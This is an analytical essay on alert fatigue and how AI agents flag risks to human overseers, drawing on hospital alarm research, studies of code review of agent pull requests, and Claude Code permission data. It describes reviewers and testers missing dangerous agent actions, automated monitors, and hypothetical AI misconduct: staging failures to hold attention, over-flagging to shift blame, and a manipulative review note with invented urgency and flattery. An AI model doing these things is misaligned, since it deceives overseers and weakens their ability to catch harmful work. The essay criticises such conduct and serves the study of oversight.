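Suppose a mistake would take 240 minutes to repair, the overseer has a 50% chance of catching it if flagged, and an interruption takes three minutes, including the time to get back to other work. At a 2% risk of a mistake, the flag saves 0.02 × 240 × 0.5 = 2.4 minutes on average, so it isn't worth sending. At a 5% risk, it saves six minutes, which justifies the interruption. The time saved equals the time lost at a 2.5% risk, which is also the threshold Horvitz's formula gives.

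The three-minute estimate is too low if the flag also makes the overseer less attentive to later ones. Suppose it makes them half a percentage point less likely to catch the problem behind each of the next 20 flags, and each of these problems has a 10% chance of causing a 240-minute loss. This adds 20 × 0.005 × 0.1 × 240 = 2.4 minutes to the expected time lost by interrupting, so the assistant should interrupt only when the risk is above 4.5%.

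This effect can decide whether a whole system of flags is worthwhile. The original detector in the table sends 1,090 flags, which take the overseer 54.5 hours to check at three minutes each. If preventing a harmful action saves 240 minutes and the overseer catches half of the 95 that the detector flags, the flags save 190 hours, so a precision of 9% is acceptable. But if false flags reduce the share the overseer catches to 10%, the flags save only 38 hours and the overseer would be better off without them. The break-even share is about 14%, so a designer needs to know how fast people stop responding.

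### How people respond to false alarms

Alarms from hospital monitors can have very low precision. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from 77 intensive care beds in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Trained nurses reviewed 12,671 alarms that warned of irregular heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* reports that other studies of such monitors found that between 86% and 99.5% of alarms were false.

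Many of the true alarms were not useful either. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 93% concerned episodes too short to need treatment. *An algorithm strategy for precise patient monitoring in a connected healthcare enterprise* reports that, in the same data, the share of alarms that were correct ranged from 3.3% for the least accurate type to 68.7% for the most accurate. A single average would hide that some alarms deserve a quick response and others hardly any. Drew and colleagues also describe a death in 2010 that followed several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators named alarm fatigue as a contributing cause.

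People respond less to alarms after false ones, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named the "cry-wolf effect" in the 1980s. Schuler describes four experiments in which Manzey and colleagues (2014) tested this effect on people running a simulated chemical plant alongside another task. Participants ignored many alarms when most were false and there was no way to check them. They ignored far fewer when they could look up whether an alarm was valid, even if checking took extra effort, but they started ignoring alarms again when the other task became more demanding. An assistant should therefore give evidence for each flag that is quick to check, such as the exact command and the folder it would delete, though busy overseers may still skip it.

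The largest study of repeated reminders, *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), analysed the electronic records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City over three and a half years. The records contained more than 1.2 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine or order a test. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. If the additional reminders caused this drop, two more per visit would cut an acceptance rate of 20% to about 10%. Acceptance also fell by 10% when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient rose by five percentage points.

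The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference to how often they accepted reminders. Ancker and colleagues also followed six new reminders from their introduction and found no steady decline in acceptance. This suggests that the number of reminders and their repetition do more damage than their age, and that an assistant will gain more by dropping repeated flags than by changing their colour. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study compared clinicians without assigning them different numbers of reminders, so those who received more may have differed in other ways. Accepting a reminder is also not always the right decision.

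More frequent alarms can slow responses only slightly. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found that staff in three Swedish emergency departments typically confirmed severe alarms in 11 seconds and minor ones in 132. It took 128 more alarms an hour to slow the response to severe alarms by one second, but only about five more to do the same for minor ones. Staff seem to have kept responding quickly to the alarms they considered important, although confirming an alarm doesn't mean dealing with its cause.

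### How reliable an aid has to be

According to Schuler, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies and estimated that an aid becomes worse than no aid when its reliability falls below about 70%. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in the results, so the figure is a rough guide.

It is also easy to misapply, because reliability in this research usually means the share of all judgements that are correct, including decisions to stay silent. The original detector in the table is right about 95% of the time by that measure, although more than nine in ten of its flags are false. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.5% of the time. For rare harms, a designer needs to look at precision and misses separately.

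Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is carrying on with other work while it is silent. False alarms weaken compliance, while misses weaken reliance, because people who don't trust a silent alarm have to keep checking for themselves.

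In Wickens and Colcombe's 2007 experiments, student pilots kept a cursor on target while an imperfect alert warned them of possible collisions. Their accuracy and tracking were better with an alert that gave four false alarms for every miss than with one that gave equal numbers of each. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that misses can be harmful enough to justify more false alarms. But more than half of the passing aircraft were on a collision course, so even the alert prone to false alarms was right in 42 of 58 alarms, or 72%. If only one action in 200 were harmful, the same hit and false-alarm rates would produce flags that were right about 1% of the time. The experiments are a good argument against cutting flags until serious problems get through, but they don't justify overwhelming overseers with false ones.

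### Trials that cut the number of alarms

If false alarms do so much damage, removing some of them should do little harm and might help. Pu, Stephen and colleagues tested this on 18 hospital wards in Melbourne (*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, 2025). Mobilisation alarms sound when a patient at risk of falling gets up from a bed or chair. At randomly chosen times, wards either reduced their use of the alarms or tried to eliminate it. Hospital managers and clinicians had decided beforehand that the alarms would be worth using only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 bed-days.

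On the wards that reduced alarms, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed-days, with an upper limit just below two. On the wards told to eliminate alarms, the upper limit was 3.68, so Pu and colleagues could not rule out an unacceptable increase. Patients there reported less disturbed sleep. The wards followed their instructions only loosely. Those told to reduce alarms stayed in the target range in 22 of 45 ward-months. The result narrowly supports reducing alarms.

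Results for drug warnings are more encouraging. Doctors in intensive care override about 90% of warnings about drug interactions, and *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that 84% of those overrides seem appropriate. The review describes a trial with 9,887 patients in which the software showed doctors only the warnings that mattered most in intensive care. Doctors then gave 12–14% fewer high-risk drug combinations, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

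An alert can also be too easy to miss. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, used a statistical model to identify neurology patients with at least a 2% risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. In half of these patients' visits, the clinician got a pop-up window, and in the rest, only an icon in the patient's record. Clinicians decided to assess the risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up but only 4% with the icon. The pop-up may have worked partly because it was rare, since only 8% of all visits qualified for either kind of alert. No suicide attempts followed in either group, so the trial could not show whether the pop-up prevented harm. Overseers may likewise miss a serious risk if an assistant shows it only in a sidebar.

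Programmes aimed at staff have had mixed results. *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* found that average response times in two intensive care units were slightly longer after the programme than before. *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder* reports response times 15–23% shorter among nurses who used a reminder tool, though responding faster to a useless alarm has little benefit.

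### Choosing how and when to flag

The simplest remedy is a higher threshold for interrupting, which under the interruption rule depends on the size of the possible loss. If an interruption takes three minutes and has a 50% chance of catching the problem, a 20-minute repair justifies a flag only when the risk is at least 30%, but a 2,400-minute repair justifies one at 0.25%. Thresholds should also fit local conditions. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* reviews a study in which adjusting heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% removed 43% of the alarms that needed no action, without making patients less safe.

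An assistant can often avoid a false alarm by waiting. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less, so a short delay would have prevented most of them. A delay is riskier for a newborn than for most software. An agent can hold back a suspicious command while it runs a test or reads another file, then flag the command only if the doubt remains.

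Some designers go further and cap the number of interruptions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents customer-service tasks in which they could question simulated customers. Each question carried a penalty, which was larger if the question was hard to read or the agent could have found the answer itself. Limiting agents to one to three questions per task cut this penalty by 36–73% and preserved 86–94% of the score they earned with unlimited questions. Having the agent check each proposed question against a memory of earlier answers reduced the penalty by another 13%.

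Zhang and colleagues also tried something closer to Horvitz's rule, in which the agent asked only if the estimated value of the answer exceeded a threshold. On a 100-point scale, the burden on attention was 30.7, slightly more than the 29.5 without any restriction. The rule depends on accurate estimates, so a simple cap may work better when the estimates are poor. But these questions were about what customers wanted, and the customers were simulated, so they didn't get tired. A cap on warnings could block the most serious one if it came after the limit was reached, so the cap should apply only to minor flags.

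Graded alarms show how likely or serious a problem is, rather than just being on or off. They give overseers a reason to treat flags differently, which the Swedish staff already seemed to do. Yet Wickens and Colcombe found no overall benefit from adding a middle level to a two-level alert. With the middle level, pilots responded faster when their other task was easy but more slowly when that task was hard. Schuler found that people who were told how likely alarms were to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than people who had to learn this themselves. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes sorting alerts by severity as feasible, based on studies at single hospitals.

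Grading flags by risk is most likely to help if each grade leads to a different action. A high-risk flag might stop the agent until somebody answers, while a low-risk one goes into the final report. Two or three levels are probably enough for a busy overseer, and the flag can include details such as "About a 5% chance that this deletes backups we can't restore." That number is useful only if the assistant's estimates are accurate, which depends on its training.

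Batching combines several minor flags into one message. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a doctor wished for a single alert when all the blood tests were back. If turning to a message takes two minutes and reading each flag takes one, ten separate flags take 30 minutes and a batch of ten takes 12. But a batch has to wait for its last item, and the overseer may only glance at a long one. Batching therefore suits problems that won't get worse in the meantime, such as unclear file names, but not a command that is about to run.

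An assistant that stays silent when all is normal spares the overseer from reading routine updates, such as a note that step 14 went as planned. But the overseer can't tell from silence whether the assistant checked and found nothing or was unable to check. The San Francisco monitors dealt with this by sounding an alarm when a poor signal made them suspend detection of irregular heart rhythms. An assistant should likewise tell the overseer when a test fails to run or when it can't open a file it was meant to examine. A small status display can reassure overseers who want to know that the assistant is still working.

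A flag is less disruptive at a natural break. Horvitz found that people wanted more time to read longer emails before getting help with scheduling. *Coordinates* (2013) describes a related system that used a person's calendar to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be. It averaged the expected disruption if they were in a meeting and the usual disruption if they weren't, weighting each by its probability. Suppose an overseer has a 75% chance of being in a meeting, and an interruption would make them lose eight minutes there or two minutes otherwise. The expected loss is 6.5 minutes. Flagging the 5% risk from the earlier example is worth only six minutes, so the agent should wait until the meeting is over, provided it can hold the action until then.

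Doctors in the alert-fatigue interviews said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. *Right Idea, Wrong Time* (2025) also names poor timing as a cause of alert fatigue. A good moment for an assistant to interrupt might be after the overseer has sent a reply or finished a file.

### When honest flags do harm and the overseer gets the blame

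Each of the 995 false flags in the first example could be honest. "This command may delete files you need" is true even if the chance is small, and the overseer can see why the assistant is saying it. But each flag makes the overseer a little less likely to read the next, so the harm adds up. An assistant that judges every flag separately will miss this cumulative effect, so its designers have to account for the total number of flags when they set the threshold.

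Designers and assistants both have reasons to set the threshold for interrupting too low. Wickens and Colcombe note that designers typically choose a low threshold because they assume that misses do more harm than false alarms. A miss also looks like the assistant's failure, whereas false alarms take up someone else's time. An assistant that flags everything can't be accused of failing to warn, because if an action later causes damage, the log will contain a warning that the overseer clicked past.

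Schuler points out that the human operator usually bears responsibility for the outcome when an automated aid gives advice. That is reasonable if the operator had a fair chance to act on the advice, but much less so if an overseer has 54 hours' worth of flags to read. Clinicians in Ancker and colleagues' study typically received more than 4,000 reminders and about 1,000 drug alerts a year. Walsh and colleagues consulted their medical centre's lawyers before their trial to avoid creating unintended liability for clinicians, who might have good reasons to disagree with an alert.

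An organisation can reduce this problem by recording, for each missed flag, how many other flags the overseer received that day and how many of those were false. It can also count false flags against the assistant when comparing versions. Otherwise, developers can make the assistant look safer just by having it warn more often.

### Signs that the threshold is wrong

A threshold is probably too low if:

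- overseers dismiss flags faster than they could read them, including flags about real problems;
- they mute or filter out whole categories;
- later reviews show that they were usually right to override the flags;
- the same flag keeps returning without new information;
- investigations of accidents find accurate flags that somebody clicked past.

Muting alarms is common in hospitals. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a survey in which 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described a colleague who didn't notice in time that a patient's blood pressure had dropped, because someone had silenced the alarm.

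A threshold is probably too high if overseers keep finding serious problems in work the assistant didn't flag, or if nearly every flag turns out to be right. If a flag is worthwhile at a 2.5% risk, an assistant that flags only near-certainties is withholding many useful warnings, even though its accuracy may look like success.

Misses are much harder to count than false flags, because nobody has a reason to look at unflagged actions. The original detector in the table leaves 18,910 actions unflagged, and only five of them are harmful. A team that checked 200 of these at random would have about a 5% chance of finding a harmful one. The team will usually learn more by checking actions that scored just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be, along with a smaller random sample in case the detector misses an entire kind of danger.

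## Getting a code reviewer to read what matters

In code review, a programmer reads a proposed change to a program before it becomes part of the product. On sites such as GitHub, the author submits the change as a pull request, and reviewers comment on it, ask for changes or approve it. Their approval covers every line, including those the assistant didn't flag, so review can catch errors the assistant missed, but only if someone reads the code.

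### Approvals rise and comments fall

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined whether people review agents' code less carefully as they get used to it. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months, starting in January 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. It sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience with agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the group with the least experience and 42.4% in the group with the most, while comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval rose less between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

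Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. Approval of these fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient about everything. The agents' changes did not get shorter.

The agents' pull requests may have improved, though, in which case approving more of them was sensible. The companies behind the four main agents all updated them during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. They favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, but better code also gives reviewers less to comment on. Their stronger evidence is that approval rose with the number of agent pull requests a person had reviewed and hardly at all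 with the date, whereas improvements in the agents should follow the date. Even this is uncertain, because each reviewer gains experience as time passes, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Counting the defects later found in approved code would help to settle the question.

The typical time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Reviewers also wrote less, so they probably had longer queues rather than reading more closely. This makes time to review a poor measure of attention.

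Many pull requests from AI agents get no visible human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 of them in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review and 23% had reviews only from AI agents, which left 16% with any visible human involvement. In projects with both agent and human-written pull requests, people were about as likely to take a visible part in the agents' (30.1%) as in the human-written ones (30.8%). But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with 2% on human-written ones. The participation figures somewhat understate human review, because a person can read a change and approve it without commenting.

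Code reviewers often missed bugs even before coding agents arrived. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding that in 54% of Mozilla code reviews, reviewers missed bugs in the changes they approved.

### Confident misses

GitHub records show what reviewers did but not which errors they missed. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested which errors people miss by having 36 programmers each do six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the automatic checks in the other two, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own tests and question the agent.

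Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Participants who knew Python better caught more defects, but those with more experience of AI agents did not.

Most participants who missed a defect had tried to check for problems. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, participants went beyond the required checks, but often what they did could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code was meant to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 tasks, participants made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In 35, they produced evidence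 of the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant.

The instructions told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants also needed to know which requirement was in doubt and what a wrong answer would look like.

Evidence from an eye-tracking experiment is more encouraging about reviewers' effort. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) had 32 software practitioners review four short Python files. People had written all the code, but some sections were labeled as AI-generated. Participants looked longer at the same code when it had the label, by up to 60% for a complex section of 25 lines. But their eyes moved across the code in jumps of about the same length either way, which suggests that they read the labeled code no more closely.

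So people don't automatically approve AI code. But Khojah and colleagues observed only a single session with a fictional tool, so their study can't show how people would review code after months of good results from a real one. They also didn't measure whether participants found the faults in the files. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding a defect also gives people something to spend time on, so this difference doesn't establish that longer reviews work better.

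### The temptation to stage failures

Task order seemed to matter a great deal in the silent-defect experiment. When a silent defect came straight after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks (50%). When one correct task came between them, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). A designer might conclude that an assistant should break something obvious just before it submits a change that needs careful reading.

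The evidence for this is thin. The 9% comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Comparing 50% with 9% also exaggerates the effect of a failure. Participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether the visible failure in that round came earlier or later, so a failure immediately beforehand may add only ten percentage points.

Even if that gain is real, staging failures would be a waste of time. Since the effect seems to disappear after one correct task, the assistant would have to stage a failure before every change. Suppose one change in 50 has a silent defect, and each staged failure takes the reviewer five minutes to sort out. Over 50 changes, the reviewer would spend 250 minutes on staged failures and catch an average of 0.1 more defects, or about 42 hours for each extra defect caught. If the assistant knew which change had the defect, it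 could point it out instead of staging a failure.

A staged failure, like any deliberate mistake made to hold attention, is manipulative unless it is part of a test the reviewer has agreed to. Reviewers who discover that a failure was staged may start to dismiss real failures as staged too.

Showing reviewers their real results is more promising. Between the two rounds, Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how their first three solutions had done. One participant, who had felt sure of all three, learned that one had failed and checked more thoroughly afterwards. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but when they did, they recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain the improvement, since every participant saw their results, and average confidence hardly changed. Still,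 the method is honest and takes little effort. An assistant could begin a review with "Two of the last 30 changes you approved here needed repairs, both in code that handles dates."

### How an assistant should submit code

These findings suggest six steps for an assistant that submits code for review. Nobody has tested the steps together, and some have better evidence than others.

**AI assistants should keep changes small.** *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. About half said they would put off or skip an AI-written pull request that was very large and not divided into parts. The survey didn't measure how many defects reviewers catch, but a change that nobody reads gets no useful review. Splitting a change can mislead reviewers when the parts are harmless separately but harmful together. For example, one part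 might let customers change their email address without a password, and another might send password resets to the new address. Each pull request should therefore name the others it depends on. Too many tiny pull requests would also bring back approval fatigue.

**An assistant can separate mechanical edits from decisions.** A mechanical edit, such as renaming a function, applies one rule everywhere, while a decision determines how the program will behave. This lets the reviewer spend time on the decisions, but only if they can trust that the assistant has sorted the changes correctly. Rahman and colleagues asked survey respondents about changes described as reorganising code without affecting what it does. If the automatic tests passed, 52.3% were likely to accept such a change from a person without further explanation, but only 19.7% were likely to accept one from an AI. The survey always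 asked about AI second and worded the question slightly differently, so the true gap may be smaller.

The assistant can supply the script that made the mechanical edits so that the reviewer can check the claim. It should also include the original request. In Khojah and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt shown with the code, either to understand the code or to check that it matched the request.

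Separating decisions from mechanical edits misleads the reviewer when a decision ends up among the mechanical edits. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that looks for changes nobody requested. One AI model describes the finished code without seeing the author's summary, and another compares this description with the developer's apparent intent. The system's scores agreed closely with human judgements on 118 test changes.

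**An AI reviewer should name the lines that need judgement.** Maddila and colleagues found that existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness, security and performance. Their replacement shows only the few most serious places, with a reason for each. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), Liu, Jabre and colleagues, another team at Meta, tested highlighting on changes that had caused real outages. They used a model that estimates how likely a change is to cause an outage, and highlighted the two sections it weighted most heavily. The highlights covered the responsible lines 54% of the time while taking up 26% of the changed lines on average. That is roughly twice as good as highlighting at random, but it still misses the responsible lines nearly half the time.

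A problem the assistant fails to highlight matters more if the highlights draw the reviewer's attention away from everything else. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, found signs of this among 29 developers reviewing small programs with planted faults. Some began with a ChatGPT review that listed, on average, 42% of the faults. Their finished reviews typically contained half the faults, no more than the reviews of developers who started without one. Developers who started with the ChatGPT review reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Their comments covered 371 different lines in all, compared with 484 when developers worked without it.

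When the starting list contained every planted fault, developers usually reported them all. A list therefore helps reviewers find the faults it includes but may hinder their search for others. ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2024, which makes omissions rarer but may also make reviewers less inclined to look for them.

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the reviewer has finished their own. This suits a short change if the reviewer has chosen to work that way, but a reviewer reading a long change may need the guidance first.

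**The assistant should say what has not been tested.** Participants in the silent-defect experiment often treated passing checks as proof that the code was correct. One who did better noticed that the supplied example didn't mix capital and lowercase letters, tested that case, and found the defect. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems highlight untested requirements, though they didn't try it. The statement has to be specific, since participants missed defects despite the general warning in their instructions. Even a specific statement can mislead by implying that the assistant has thoroughly tested everything else. A complete list of untested conditions would be endless, so the assistant should list the few that could cause real damage and say that the list is partial.

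**An assistant can offer a test that could prove the code wrong.** In the refund task, a useful note would have been: "Enter a charge of £20 and a refund of £20. The balance should be zero." This gives the reviewer both an input likely to expose the defect and the correct result. Knowing the correct result would help people who see evidence of the defect but don't recognise it. Respondents to Rahman and colleagues' survey asked for evidence suited to the change, such as speed measurements or a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new.

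An assistant that misunderstands the request may build the same mistake into both the code and the test. If it thinks refunds don't affect the balance, it will write a test that expects £20, and the test will pass. The expected answer should therefore come from the request and be stated in words the reviewer can check without reading the code.

**The assistant should state its confidence in each part of a change.** This step has the least direct support, as none of these experiments tested it. The argument for it is that reviewers need to know where to spend their time, and a single rating such as "95% confident overall" doesn't show them. The assistant might be almost certain about 860 lines and doubtful about 40. But a high rating also encourages the reviewer to skip that part, so an overconfident assistant will steer them away from its own mistakes. Reviewers may not correct for this,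 since developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had listed. The assistant should give figures only if its record supports them.

### One change, four notes

Suppose an online shop asks its assistant to move the checkout to a new version of a payment library. Of the 900 lines in the change, 860 only rename functions. The other 40 make the program retry a payment if the bank doesn't answer in time. If the bank had already taken the money and only its reply was late, the customer could pay twice.

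The reviewer has 20 minutes and can carefully read ten lines a minute, so 200 lines in total. Suppose that among 1,000 changes like this one, 100 have a serious defect in the 40 risky lines and 20 have one in the other 860. Suppose also that a reviewer who carefully reads a faulty line notices the fault 60% of the time.

The silent note reads:

> Moves the checkout to version 5 of the payment library. All 212 tests pass.

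Both sentences are true, but together they imply that the tests are a good reason to approve the change. No test covers a late reply from the bank, so the note is misleading if the assistant knows about that gap. With no guidance, the reviewer reads 200 lines more or less at random. Across the 1,000 changes, they catch about 16 of the 120 defects.

The over-flagged note reads:

> Please check these 30 points carefully. 1: Renamed a function in the shopping basket, which may affect other code. 2: Renamed a function in the receipts, which may affect other code. […] 17: Added a second payment attempt, which may affect payments. […]

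Each point in the note is true, but the note gives a possible double payment no more emphasis than a new function name. If the 30 points cover 600 lines, including the risky 40, the reviewer has time for a third of them and catches about 23 defects. If someone pays twice, the assistant's developers can still say that the note mentioned the risk in point 17.

The manipulative note reads:

When a bug is charging customers twice, an assistant can mark the review as urgent, tell the reviewer about the double charges, and ask them to read the payment code before 5 p.m.

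The new code isn't in use yet, so it has charged nobody. The assistant has also made up the deadline and added flattery. A reviewer who believes the note may well read the right 40 lines, but evidence on urgency makes even this doubtful. In *An Eye for Trust*, Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026) gave 37 students bug fixes to review and varied whether each was labeled high or low priority. The students spent longer on the high-priority fixes (449 seconds compared with 406) but were not significantly more accurate.

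The students also rated the high-priority fixes as better code, although the label had nothing to do with quality, and 68% said urgency didn't affect whether they accepted a fix. If professionals respond similarly, false urgency could make them think better of the code without realizing it. The students put more effort into the tests when the priority was high and into the changed code when it was low. In this example the tests all pass, so the tests would be the wrong place to look.

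Suppose the note works perfectly the first time, and the reviewer reads all 40 risky lines and 160 others. At that rate they would catch about 62 defects. Once they discover the exaggeration, they may start to ignore these notes. If they ignore half of them and read at random in those cases, they would catch about 39.

The honest note reads:

> I suggest reading lines 412–451 of the payments file first. They retry a payment if the bank doesn't answer within ten seconds, so the customer could pay twice if the bank has already taken the money. I think there's about a 10% chance of a serious fault here. I haven't tested a late reply, because our simulated bank always answers at once. You could test this by having it take a £20 payment and wait 15 seconds before replying. The customer should pay £20, not £40. The other 860 lines only rename functions. I think the chance of a serious fault there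 is about 2%, but I may have missed something. Running the attached script on the old code should reproduce those lines exactly.

This note is as direct about the danger as the manipulative one, but it passes the five-question test. It also gives the reviewer a way to find the fault without spotting it in the code. Even without using that method, a reviewer who reads the 40 lines and then 160 others catches about 62 defects, and this result doesn't depend on withholding information from them.

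The honest note can still do harm if the assistant is wrong about where the risk is. A reviewer who reads only the 40 named lines catches about 60 defects if the assistant's estimates are right, but only 36 if those lines contain half the serious defects. If the lines contain less than about 22%, the reviewer would catch more defects by ignoring the note and reading 200 lines at random.

The assistant can reduce this risk by submitting the renaming and the payment decision as two pull requests. The reviewer can then run the script on the first to find any of its 860 lines that do more than rename a function. The second is only 40 lines, so the reviewer can read all of it before looking at the assistant's list of doubts.

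## Permission requests, check-ins and final reports on long agent tasks

An agent on a long task may delete files, send emails and change live records before anyone reads the result. Its overseer therefore has to pay attention during the work too, when the agent proposes a plan, asks permission or reports progress. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, relied mainly on permission requests. By default, it asked users before it ran a command or modified a file.

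### One dangerous command among dozens

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why the company changed the default. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

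The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check, an AI model that reviews an agent's actions before they run, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well regardless of session length.

These testers had nothing of their own to lose, and people guarding their own projects might read more carefully, so 13.6% may underestimate the share of dangerous commands that developers catch in real work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which should have helped them. It is unclear how these influences balance out, but to match the automated check, developers working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did.

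The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain. Anthropic doesn't report randomizing when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands testers refused, and a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%.

Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the check caught. Six is a small number, but it gives no sign that tired people are good at catching what the check misses.

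Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of how attentive they are, because most commands are harmless. If one in 200 were harmful, a perfect overseer would approve 99.5%. Because users approve nearly every request, training an assistant on their approvals would also teach it very little.

Users' changes to their settings are better evidence of approval fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. Some rules allowed every command. Many others allowed any program in a language such as Python, which has nearly the same effect because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode with no permission requests.

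Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This fits the trial but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used each one for different work. The safety systems may also have been more likely to flag one kind of session than the other.

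### Plans get more scrutiny than commands

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, 13 times the rate at which they refuse single actions. This suggests that they read plans before answering. It doesn't show that they catch 39% of bad plans, because a plan offers more to disagree with than a command that lists files, and a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

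An agent has good reason to ask for attention when it proposes a plan. The overseer is still fresh that early in the task, and changing the plan wastes little work. The plan can also be written in ordinary language, and judging it depends on what the overseer wants, which the overseer knows better than the agent does. Judging a request to run a command usually depends on spotting a technical danger, which software may do better.

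People also move away from approving single actions as they gain experience. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers studied how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

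Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, but The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to stop something dangerous. The interruptions are therefore good evidence that people steer the work, but weaker evidence that they would notice a harmful command.

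The agent can also stop on its own to ask the overseer a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval for an action in 11%. Most of these questions are about things the overseer may know and the agent may not. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Claude also classified the reasons for stopping itself, and the researchers could not check those classifications by reading the sessions.

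### How an automated check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version of the check. It sorts actions into three groups:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, along with any that the user has specifically allowed.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the overseer can review and undo them later.
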